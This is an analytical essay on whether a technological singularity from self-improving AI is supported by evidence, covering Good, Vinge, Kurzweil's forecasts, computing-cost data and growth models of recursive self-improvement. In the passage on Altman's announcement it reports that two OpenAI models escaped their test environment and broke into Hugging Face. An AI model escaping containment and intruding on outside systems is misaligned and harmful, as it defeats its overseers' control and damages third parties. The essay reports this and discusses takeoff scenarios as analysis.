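# Does current evidence support a technological singularity through self-improving machines?

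## What the singularity claim says

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which technological change, driven by machines smarter than people, becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Most versions of the idea rest on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better successor, which does the same in turn. Writers call this process an intelligence explosion if it is strong enough to keep speeding up on its own. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that it marks the point where a function breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity. Here, the function is the rate of progress.

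Taken literally, a singularity means growth that reaches infinity on a set date, which requires a doubling time that keeps shrinking. A quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date, and no year on its curve differs in kind from any other. Most people who use the word don't expect a literal infinity. They mean some sort of break in human history, and they disagree about its cause and how sudden it will be.

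### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Accounts of the idea usually start with Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, a mathematician who helped to design early electronic computers. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. This single sentence is in Ulam's words, not von Neumann's, and does not mention thinking machines. It appears in a passage about whether later generations would still value abstract science.

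The machines came in with the British statistician I. J. Good. His argument, in the abstract of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and in a well-known passage of the same paper, goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
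3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines. (People designed the first one, so a better designer than people should be able to improve on it.)
4. The better machines could do the same in turn, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He also said it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

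The failed date does not undermine the argument, which claims only what would follow if such a machine existed. The first three steps nearly follow from the definition. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which requires each new machine to be enough of an improvement, and to arrive soon enough, for the process to accelerate. Good's passage gives no figures for either, and later critics have focused on that omission. Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Unlike the engineers who came later, he expected that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. His own contribution was a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning.

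Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the two strands at a NASA symposium in March 1993. His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), gave the event its name and its dramatic tone. In the abstract, he predicts that humans will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly after. He is more careful in the body of the essay. Because he had been told that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years in the abstract ended in 2023, but the later window runs until 2030.

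Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and he noted that von Neumann seemed to have only "normal progress" in mind. Without superhuman minds, he thought, people would get a glut of new technology that they never properly absorbed. He listed four routes to such minds: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He could describe what happens a month or two after the breakthrough, "or a day or two", only by analogy with the rise of humankind.

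He also said what he would expect to see if he was wrong, which forecasters in this field rarely do. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex design work needed to continue the trend. The world would have some very powerful hardware but no way to improve it further. His test makes the automation of design work the central question, and most of the present evidence concerns it too.

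The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ...", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines. He calls this merger the Singularity. He bases both dates on his law of accelerating returns, the thesis that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps build the next. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own past predictions 86 percent accurate; some independent estimates are much lower.

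Kurzweil's schedule is far slower than Vinge's. Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI a takeoff, and they consider it fast if it takes months or less. Vinge pictured a fast takeoff, while Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between a machine that matches people and the transformation he predicts. Evidence could therefore refute one forecast without refuting the other.

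### Three claims under one name

Popular accounts of the singularity run together three claims that need separate evidence.

The acceleration claim is that technological progress across many fields gets faster over time. Ulam's sentence about von Neumann contains only this claim. The self-improvement claim is that AI systems can do a useful part of the work of making better AI systems. Good's third step is a strong form of it. The runaway claim is that this self-improvement feeds on itself so strongly that it transforms the world within years or less.

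The technology writer Kevin Kelly has admitted mixing some of these ideas together. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that the older idea of a singularity was a phase transition, like crossing the horizon of a black hole, and that people had since conflated it with the intelligence explosion, which is one possible way to reach it. He now thinks it is better to separate the two, because such a transition could come well before anything that deserves to be called an AI singularity.

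Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Technology could accelerate for a century with people doing all the inventing, which would satisfy the acceleration claim without any self-improving machines. AI systems could give real help in improving their successors without causing runaway progress, if each round of improvement brought a smaller gain than the last or had to wait for new chips. Or the self-improvement loop could run away inside AI laboratories while drug trials, house building and power station construction continued at their old pace. The runaway claim therefore requires both that the loop sustain its own acceleration and that its results spread into the wider world. Steady progress without an explosion could still change the world a great deal if it went on for long enough.

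Long records of many technologies and of the productivity of whole economies can help test the acceleration claim. Rapid progress in computer chips or AI models alone is little evidence about technology in general. For the self-improvement claim, we need records of which parts of the work on a new model were done by earlier models, and of whether their help made the new model arrive sooner or perform better. It is much harder to establish that their help had this effect than to identify the work they did. A company can count how much of its code an AI system wrote, but it can't tell from that count how long the same work would have taken without the system.

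The runaway claim requires still more evidence. A single speed-up, even a large one, does not establish it, because a workforce's productivity could double once and then level off. The speed-up would have to grow from one generation of models to the next, with signs that no bottleneck will stop that growth. A bottleneck is an input, such as computing power or human review, whose scarcity limits the whole process even when other inputs are plentiful.

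### What "improving itself" means for a current model

The systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. Training has two main stages.

In pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, and at each point the network predicts the next fragment of a word. A training program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts all the weights slightly to make the right answer a little more likely. After trillions of these steps, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of what looks like reasoning, since all of these help with prediction.

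Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or repairing a faulty program so that it passes a set of tests, and each attempt gets a score. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more frequent. Developers rely heavily on this stage to turn a text predictor into an agent, an AI model that works through many steps, using tools to do things like edit files and run programs.

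Both stages use computing power, meaning time on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Researchers also use it for many smaller experiments, which test ideas before they are tried on a full-sized model. To find out whether a change has helped, developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. A model can do well on benchmarks and still perform poorly in actual use.

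Developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends, so answering a million questions does not change the network. The model does not become more intelligent by thinking about itself, as machines do in much of the fiction on this subject. Its developers can get better results from it with better instructions and tools or more computing time per question, but a substantially better model usually requires a new round of training.

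At present, "improving itself" means helping to train a successor, which is a different set of weights. An agent can write and debug the training software, produce or filter training text, and build the tasks and scoring programs for reinforcement learning. It can also propose experiments, run them, read the results, and help design chips. People may still choose the goals, pay for the computing power and decide when to start the training run. Each cycle typically takes months, and much of that time is spent waiting for computations to finish. Vinge foresaw something similar, which he called intelligence amplification, in which people and computers together do what neither could do alone. He thought it might be an easier route to superhuman ability than pure AI.

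### Altman's announcement

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that the singularity had begun. He was a guest on the podcast Relentless, in an episode released on July 25 (Morse, *Sam Altman – How to Start a Startup*, 2026). *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) transcribes his words as "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment." Altman recalled that he and his colleagues had talked about the singularity over lunch ten years earlier, but not seriously.

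Those words alone do not express any one of the three claims in particular. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interpreted them as a claim that the technology can now improve itself and so produce rapid progress, but that is the reporter's reading and is not explicit in the quoted remarks. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* gives a longer account, in which Altman describes AI progress as an exponential curve with no single tipping point and calls the present a decisive period in which the curve could go one way or another.

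His essay of the year before, *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), is more explicit. Published on his blog on June 10, it opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman asserts the acceleration claim outright, writing that the rate of technological progress "will keep accelerating". He asserts the self-improvement claim in a weak form. He writes that existing tools will help researchers make better AI systems, and that although this differs from a system rewriting its own code with no human involved, it is "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He adds other loops, such as profits that pay for more data centres and, later, robots that build more robots.

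On runaway progress, he says that if AI lets researchers do ten years' work in one year, or in one month, the rate of progress will be quite different, but he does not say that this has happened. His only figure for present effects is that scientists report being two or three times more productive, and he names no study. He expects the change to feel manageable to those who live through it, because exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, yet is "one smooth curve". That view is coherent, but it abandons what Vinge meant by "singularity", which was a point where the old models fail. A smooth curve has no such point, and if every stretch of it looks much the same from the inside, one could have announced the singularity in 2016 with about as much justification as in 2026.

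The remark was forceful because of its timing rather than its content. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped their closed environment during a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Elon Musk, responding to a post that mentioned the break-in, also declared that "We are in the Singularity." Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident fell short because the models had set no goals of their own and could not sustain themselves. He is right that they were pursuing a task people had given them, but the self-improvement loop does not require that kind of independence. A system could speed up the making of its successor while obeying people, as Good's proviso about docility assumed, and it might disobey them without contributing to its successor at all.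 The break-in is evidence about what agents can do and how well their makers contain them, but it does not show whether AI is speeding up AI research.

Other critics dispute the idea of a threshold. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, object that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of ability, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a good reason to distrust any date given for machines "overtaking" humanity. It is a weaker objection to self-improvement, which needs skill at AI research but might not need many of a child's abilities. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) reports a more direct objection from several researchers, who say that current models still depend on people for objectives, computing infrastructure and training methods.

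Even some people most alarmed by the pace of AI place full-strength recursive self-improvement in the future. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz urges readers to prepare both for the possibility that it and superintelligence arrive in 2027 and for the possibility that neither arrives that year.

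## Is technology as a whole accelerating?

The best-known case for acceleration is Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which describes technology as an evolutionary process driven by feedback. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, for example, so a better computer helps them design its replacement sooner. People also spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and Kurzweil argues that this increases the rate of growth itself.

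Ray Kurzweil applied his law of accelerating returns to "all of technology". In 2001 he estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the 2001 rate. He measured progress by the time between "paradigm shifts", ranging from the first cells to the World Wide Web. There is no agreed unit for a paradigm shift, and anyone who applies a looser standard to recent events than to old ones will find acceleration. The case is much stronger for computing, where researchers can count the calculations per second that a dollar buys. But this is evidence about technology as a whole only to the extent that computing is typical.

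### The equations

Kurzweil's model starts with V, the power of computing in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = aW, where a is a constant, so both quantities grow exponentially with a fixed doubling time.

To get faster growth, he assumes that spending on computing also rises exponentially, in proportion to e^(bt). The equation becomes dW/dt = ae^(bt)W, and the growth rate of knowledge rises in proportion to spending. If spending doubles every five years, so does the growth rate. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential. The solution printed in the 2001 essay is a slower curve, e raised to a multiple of t², whose growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. *The Law of Accelerating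 Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), gives the correct solution, W = C·exp[(a/b)e^(bt)].

The appendix also considers equations that give infinite knowledge on a set date.

| Assumption | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge grows in proportion to computing power | dW/dt = aW | Exponential growth with a fixed doubling time |
| The same, with spending on computing rising exponentially | dW/dt = ae^(bt)W | Double exponential growth: the doubling time shrinks, but W is finite on every date |
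| The growth of knowledge rises with the square of existing knowledge | dW/dt = W² | W reaches infinity on a set date |

Kurzweil rejects the equation with a squared term because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matches his data. His Singularity is therefore an extremely steep part of a curve that never becomes infinite.

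All of the acceleration in his basic model comes from growth in spending, which he assumes rather than derives. If spending levelled off, the model would return to plain exponential growth. He also treats *a* as constant, which economists who find falling research productivity would dispute.

The model also leaves out human researchers. The roboticist Hans Moravec included them and got a similar curve from different assumptions. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) supposes that a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, and that each addition multiplies computer power by a constant factor. This produces an ordinary Moore's law, with no feedback from computers to research. If computers do the research instead, the same assumptions produce a singularity. Moravec thought his multiplying assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often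 makes old knowledge obsolete. When he weakened it, the boundary between exponential growth and a singularity lay somewhere between V = W and V = W², where V is computer power and W is knowledge. A modest change in an assumption that is very hard to measure can therefore decide the outcome.

### What a straight line on a logarithmic chart proves

On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. A straight line means the quantity is growing by a constant percentage, and a line that bends upward means the percentage itself is rising. Growth of 2 percent a year and growth of 50 percent a year both appear as straight lines, but the line for 50 percent is steeper.

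A straight line on a logarithmic chart does not show what causes the growth, since both Moravec's steady human research and Kurzweil's self-reinforcing improvement in computers would produce one. The line alone is also no reason to expect the growth to continue. The scale also makes large errors look small. On a chart that spans twelve powers of ten, an error by a factor of three is hard to see, although at 50 percent growth a year it amounts to almost three years of progress.

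Kurzweil claimed that computing speed per dollar was growing faster than exponentially. When he plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, the points curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested this kind of claim properly in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They used six data series on storage, data transmission and calculation speed, five of which went back to the nineteenth century, and counted only technologies that set a new record. In all six, they rejected a constant exponential growth rate because doubling times had shrunk. This is good evidence that improvement in information technology accelerated over the long run, but the data came from a collection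 published in 2006 and so miss most of the slowdown in processor improvement.

Their next result is less helpful to Kurzweil. They compared his double exponential with two exponentials joined at a break, and with a curve that reaches infinity on a set date. All three fitted the past closely, so they could not tell from the data which was right, but the projections differed wildly. The estimated dates for infinity were too uncertain to be useful. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a trend that followed such a curve would have to break before that date, which means that a century of accelerating data can be a reason to doubt that the acceleration will last.

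### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil said in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009) that the computation a dollar buys had increased a trillionfold in a century, with no visible effect from the world wars or the Great Depression. The economist William Nordhaus found a similar gain in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), estimating that performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the measure.

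The shape of Nordhaus's curve is different, however. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) found perhaps a tenfold gain in the century before the Second World War, a sharp acceleration around the war, and average growth of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. *Trends in the cost of computing*, by AI Impacts, reports that growth in his data was less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 percent after 1980. This does not look much like smooth acceleration under a single law.

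Moore's law describes only the later part of this history. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the interval to two years. For a long time smaller transistors also used proportionately less power, so engineers could fit more of them onto a chip without making it run hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2004, and processor clock speeds stalled soon afterwards.

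Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured the cost of a given amount of computation on general-purpose processors, mostly in servers. Their logarithmic rates convert to annual declines of about 36 percent from 2000 to 2005, 19 percent from 2005 to 2015, and only 3 percent from 2015 to 2022. The last figure is an average of four benchmarks, one of which showed rising costs. Without that benchmark, the decline would be about 9 percent a year, still a steep slowdown.

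Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that a new paradigm, probably three-dimensional circuits, would take over, as others had before. Much AI computation did move to a different kind of chip, the graphics processor, which was designed for video and performs many calculations in parallel. Coyle and Hampton's figures imply that the cost of computation on these chips fell by about 28 percent a year from 2006 to 2015 and 17 percent a year from then to 2022. Progress continued, but more slowly than it had with ordinary processors at the start of the century, whereas Kurzweil had written that each new paradigm "picks up the pace".

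The pace has since improved. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew by 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. Almost all of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The estimate uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which software often doesn't reach. Even taken at face value, 49 percent is slightly below Nordhaus's average for 1940 to 2001 and about half the growth rate that Kurzweil reported in 2001. Computing is still getting cheaper exponentially, but no faster than it did a generation ago.

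The total computing power that developers use for AI has grown far more quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train leading language models has increased fivefold each year since 2020. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and cheaper computation accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 1.5. This fits Kurzweil's idea that success draws in resources, but such growth cannot continue for long. At that rate of cost growth, if a training run cost 100 million dollars, its successor five years later would cost more than 50 billion. Growth in chip supply has already slowed. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

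### Fields that did not follow computing

Most technologies have improved much more slowly. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil calculated long-run rates of improvement for some technologies that modern life depends on. American corn yields have risen by about 2 percent a year since 1950, and the efficiency of indoor lighting by 2.6 percent a year since 1881. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by about 1.7 percent a year between 1950 and 2010. Gains in most of these fields lie between 1.5 and 3 percent a year, and at 2 percent a doubling takes 35 years.

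Intercontinental travel speed rose quickly and then levelled off. Large ocean liners travelled at about 35 kilometres an hour in 1900. By 1958 the Boeing 707 flew at 885 kilometres an hour, an average rise of 5.6 percent a year. The Boeing 787, which entered service half a century later, cruises only a few percent faster. Engines and computers improved throughout that half-century, but travel speed did not return to its earlier rate of growth.

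Such figures contradict the law as Kurzweil stated it in 2001, when he applied it to all technology. A narrower law about information technologies fits the evidence better, but it does not establish that technology in general is accelerating. To argue that it is, Kurzweil has to predict that computing will speed up other fields, such as medicine, energy and transport, and that prediction requires evidence from those fields.

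Growth in productivity, the value an economy produces from a given amount of work and other inputs, slowed in many countries from the mid-2000s, even as computation kept getting cheaper. If information technology were speeding up everything else, we would expect productivity to grow faster. Coyle and Hampton cite work showing that labour productivity growth in Britain's information and communication sector more than halved between the decade before 2008 and the decade after it, though it was still the fastest of any sector. Some economists conclude that digital inventions are less useful than those of the earlier twentieth century. Others think the benefits are delayed because firms must first retrain staff and reorganise their work. Coyle and Hampton lean towards the second explanation and find that computing power is not what holds productivity back. If they are right, an acceleration could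 still come, but it had not appeared in the figures they reviewed, and cheaper chips alone would not produce it.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) questions whether technology is accelerating by comparing his own life, which began in 1956, with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power. He had seen computing transformed and contraception change society, but little else on that scale. His comparison depends on which inventions he lists, just as Kurzweil's paradigm shifts do. He also notes that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent during his grandmother's lifetime. That is a better measure of what technology did for people, but mortality cannot fall below zero, so later generations could not repeat the achievement however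 good their medicine was. Nordmann shows that acceleration is far from obvious in ordinary life, but he does not show that progress slowed.

Nordmann was also suspicious of applying Moore's law to other fields. Between 2002 and 2006, the rate at which a person could send signals from the brain to a computer rose from 2 to 40 bits a minute, and enthusiasts projected that it would match the speed of speech by 2020. He replied that the rate was limited by the great concentration the user needed, which faster electronics would not remove.

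The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar view in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), although he shared many of Kurzweil's hopes. He accepted that superintelligent AI broke no law of physics, but doubted the timing. Progress in transport and energy seemed to him to have slowed, and researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that would have to be settled before human-level AI. In the comments under the essay, he defended Kurzweil's use of the word "singularity", reasoning that one might expect a literal singularity if civilisation advances through exponential bursts and the time each burst takes is itself shrinking exponentially. He thought Kurzweil was too optimistic that the trends would hold.

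When pressed for a guess, Aaronson said that human-level AI seemed likely to take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. In 2026, that estimate looks far too long. His observation about transport and energy does not depend on the estimate, and Smil's figures for travel speed support the observation.

### S-curves and the problem of dating the bend

The standard objection to any exponential forecast is that growth eventually reaches a limit. An epidemic spreads exponentially while almost everyone is susceptible, then slows as fewer people remain to infect. A curve that starts slowly, rises steeply and then flattens in this way is called an S-curve or sigmoid.

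Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology levels off, and he describes Moore's law itself as an S-curve. He holds that a succession of such curves, each starting as the last one flattens, adds up to a continuing exponential. Computing had already changed paradigm four times when he wrote, which gives the argument some historical support. But the succession can stop if no one has enough reason to pay for the next paradigm, as happened with aircraft. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) attributes the rise in the airspeed record to three or four generations of engine, each replacing one that had reached its limit. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

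Alexander's main point, however, is that knowing a curve must flatten does not tell you when it will, and forecasters have a poor record of guessing. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in various countries were about to level off, but they kept falling. Successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* forecast that the growth of solar power would stall, but it did not. Early in 2026, a team from the Wharton business school forecast that AI progress would flatten, based on curves fitted to data from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The next model to appear did better than the team had forecast.

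He chose these examples because they were failures, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed. A single model is also weak evidence against the Wharton curve. The examples do show that "all exponentials end" is useless as a forecast unless someone can name the limit and estimate how far away it is.

For trends that no one understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably continue for about as long as it already has. In the law's simplest form, the probability that a trend that has lasted a years will last at least x more is a/(a + x). If the current era of AI scaling began in 2019, this formula gives it even odds of lasting another seven years and a 22 percent chance of ending within two.

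The same rule, applied to travel speed in 1958, would have given even odds of another 58 years of growth, just as growth was ending. One miss does not discredit a rule that gives only probabilities, but it is a reason to study the mechanism where possible, as Alexander advises. For AI, the visible parts of the mechanism are chip prices, chip supply and investors' willingness to pay. None of this gives much support to the runaway claim. If the current trend lasts until 2033, that would be seven more years of the same growth, whereas a self-reinforcing loop would need growth to keep speeding up.

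### How Kurzweil's dated predictions have scored

Kurzweil often cites his forecasting record in support of his method. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009 at length. When the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of its predictions had failed, Kurzweil responded with his own tally. According to the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), Kurzweil judged 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil later graded 147 predictions for 2009 from the same book. He counted 115 as correct and another 12 as essentially correct, which gives his figure of 86 percent.

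The New Atlantis reports, however, that Alex Knapp, who reviewed the same book's predictions for 2009 at Forbes, found most of them wrong. One was that advances in computing would have brought continued economic expansion, but much of the world was in a deep recession in 2009.

Part of the gap comes from how readers count predictions. One count of the same chapter found 108 predictions and another found 147. A reader who splits a paragraph into several easy statements and one hard one will report a higher score than a reader who judges it whole. For instance, Kurzweil correctly predicted that people in 2009 would mostly use portable computers, but he was wrong to add that they would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies.

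The larger part comes from loose wording. Kurzweil tends to count a prediction as correct if the technology exists, while critics ask whether people commonly use it. He had predicted that displays built into eyeglasses would project images into the eye. When Anissimov objected, he replied that some such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. He defended a forecast about translated telephone calls by pointing to phone apps that appeared at the end of 2009. He also maintained that many if not most chips already used three-dimensional designs, but Rennie cites a market survey that expected such designs to have only about a quarter of the memory market, and 6 percent of the rest, by 2015. Independent graders make errors too, since they may not have heard of a product that exists, but a generous reading after the event can make almost any vague prediction count as correct.

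Predictions with numbers are easier to check. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, and that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing by about 2023. By 2005 he had halved the estimate for the brain and kept the date. On Epoch AI's figures, a thousand dollars' worth of AI chips delivered about 5.6 × 10^14 bit-operations a second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^15 at the end of 2025. A calculation on 8-bit numbers uses eight bit-operations, so counting each bit-operation as a full calculation is generous to Kurzweil. Even so, the chips fell short of his 2001 figure by a factor of about 36 in 2023 and 14 at the end of 2025. Growth of 49 percent a year would close the remaining gap in six to seven years, or somewhat less after allowing for inflation since 2001.

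That would make the forecast about nine years late, which is not bad for a prediction made 22 years ahead. The forecast covers only hardware, and Kurzweil wrote that computing on the scale of the brain was necessary but not sufficient for human-level ability. He also forecast that a machine will be able to pass as human by 2029, which is three years away. He has a 20,000-dollar bet on this with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor.

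## When a self-improvement loop would run away

Economists and philosophers have since turned Good's argument into mathematical models, and in 2026 several of them tried to supply the figures he left out. Most of the models are based on one equation.

### One equation, three outcomes

In dA/dt = c·A^p, A is the level of AI technology and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant c sets the starting pace. The exponent p is an elasticity, meaning that when A rises by 1 percent, that speed changes by p percent.

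Suppose A starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year. Technology then first grows at a rate of 50 percent a year for any p, but its later growth depends on p.

| Years elapsed | A if p = 0.5 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

With p at 0.5, the solution is A = (1 + t/4)², where t is the time in years. Technology keeps improving, but after four years its growth rate has halved to 25 percent a year. With p at 1, A = e^(t/2), which is exponential growth. With p at 1.5, A = 1/(1 − t/4)², which becomes infinite at four years. For any p above 1, A becomes infinite after 1/(c(p − 1)) years, which is twenty years when p is 1.1.

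The row for the first year shows why p is hard to estimate from recent data. By then the slowest and fastest cases differ by only 14 percent, a gap that a rough measure of AI capability could easily miss.

A model of invention that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 helps explain what p stands for in AI research. The speed of progress is δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), where A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for its productivity. λ is below one if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above zero if each discovery makes the next one harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, which is less than one, so the growth rate falls unless the research workforce keeps expanding.

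AI changes the result because it can make the amount of research labour depend on A. If a new algorithm lets a model do the same work with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies. In the extreme case where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in step with A, and p becomes 1 + λ − β. Progress runs away if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, p is 1.2. If β is 0.9 instead, p is 0.8, and progress slows down even though machines still do all the research. Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion, so it does not justify Good's "unquestionably".

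### Why generations have to get shorter

A better model helps with AI research only after someone has designed, trained and tested it. The equation omits this delay because it treats progress as continuous, with each tiny improvement immediately speeding up the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the length of one cycle of the loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach infinity on a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

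If improvements arrive once a year in the case that went to infinity, where p is 1.5, A rises each year by 0.5·A^1.5, using its level at the start of that year. After four years A is about 8.8 instead of infinite. After eight it is roughly 4,100, so growth is still much faster than exponential, but A is finite on every date.

Now suppose that the first generation takes one year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. Infinitely many generations then fit into two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Even if each generation adds only a fixed amount, capability passes every finite level before the two years are over. Generations lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … years also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. Capability then stays finite at any given date, however large the gain per generation. Under Ord's theorem, reaching infinity by a set date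 requires both that the generation times have a finite sum and that the gains have an infinite one.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop of this kind in 1985. If the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve, each doubling of computer speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling took two years, computer speed would become infinite after four years.

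No one expects the halving to go on forever. Ord points out that some loops are very short, such as an AI system rewriting the software around a model in seconds. These short loops affect only a small part of what makes a model good at research, so their gains should run out quickly if nothing else changes. Better pretraining methods take months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

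If the time per generation stopped halving at one month, the first four generations would take about 22 months, and twelve more would follow each year. AI technology would then improve exponentially, about threefold a year if each generation brought a 10 percent gain and 130-fold if each brought 50 percent.

Ord thinks it plausible that growth would start at the pace of human researchers, accelerate as AI takes over the work, settle into a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally plateau. His theorem does not rule out a fast takeoff. He notes that even a loop that only made research ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year. Under the theorem, the shortest achievable generation time determines where the acceleration stops, and Ord suggests that regulators could require AI companies to report their generation times.

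He also cautions that a steep rise on one measure may be weak evidence about intelligence in general. For example, an AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate. A system that became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still learn slowly or lack original ideas.

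### The loops inside AI research

A self-improvement loop can accelerate for years without heading toward infinity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 15, 2026), the economist Tom Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues therefore ask only when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They represent AI research as a diagram in which each arrow has an elasticity.

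The central loop has two steps. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same amount of training, and that model helps researchers find better algorithms. Existing algorithms also directly affect the search for new ones, usually by slowing it, because researchers use up the easy improvements first.

The elasticities along a loop multiply because each step acts on the result of the step before. Suppose a 1 percent gain in the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's capability by 0.8 percent, and each 1 percent gain in capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.5 percent. The original gain then raises the pace of discovery by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 percent. Separate loops add, so if the same gain also raises the pace of discovery directly by 0.3 percent, the total elasticity is 0.7. This total is the p of the opening equation, and because it is below one, growth slows.

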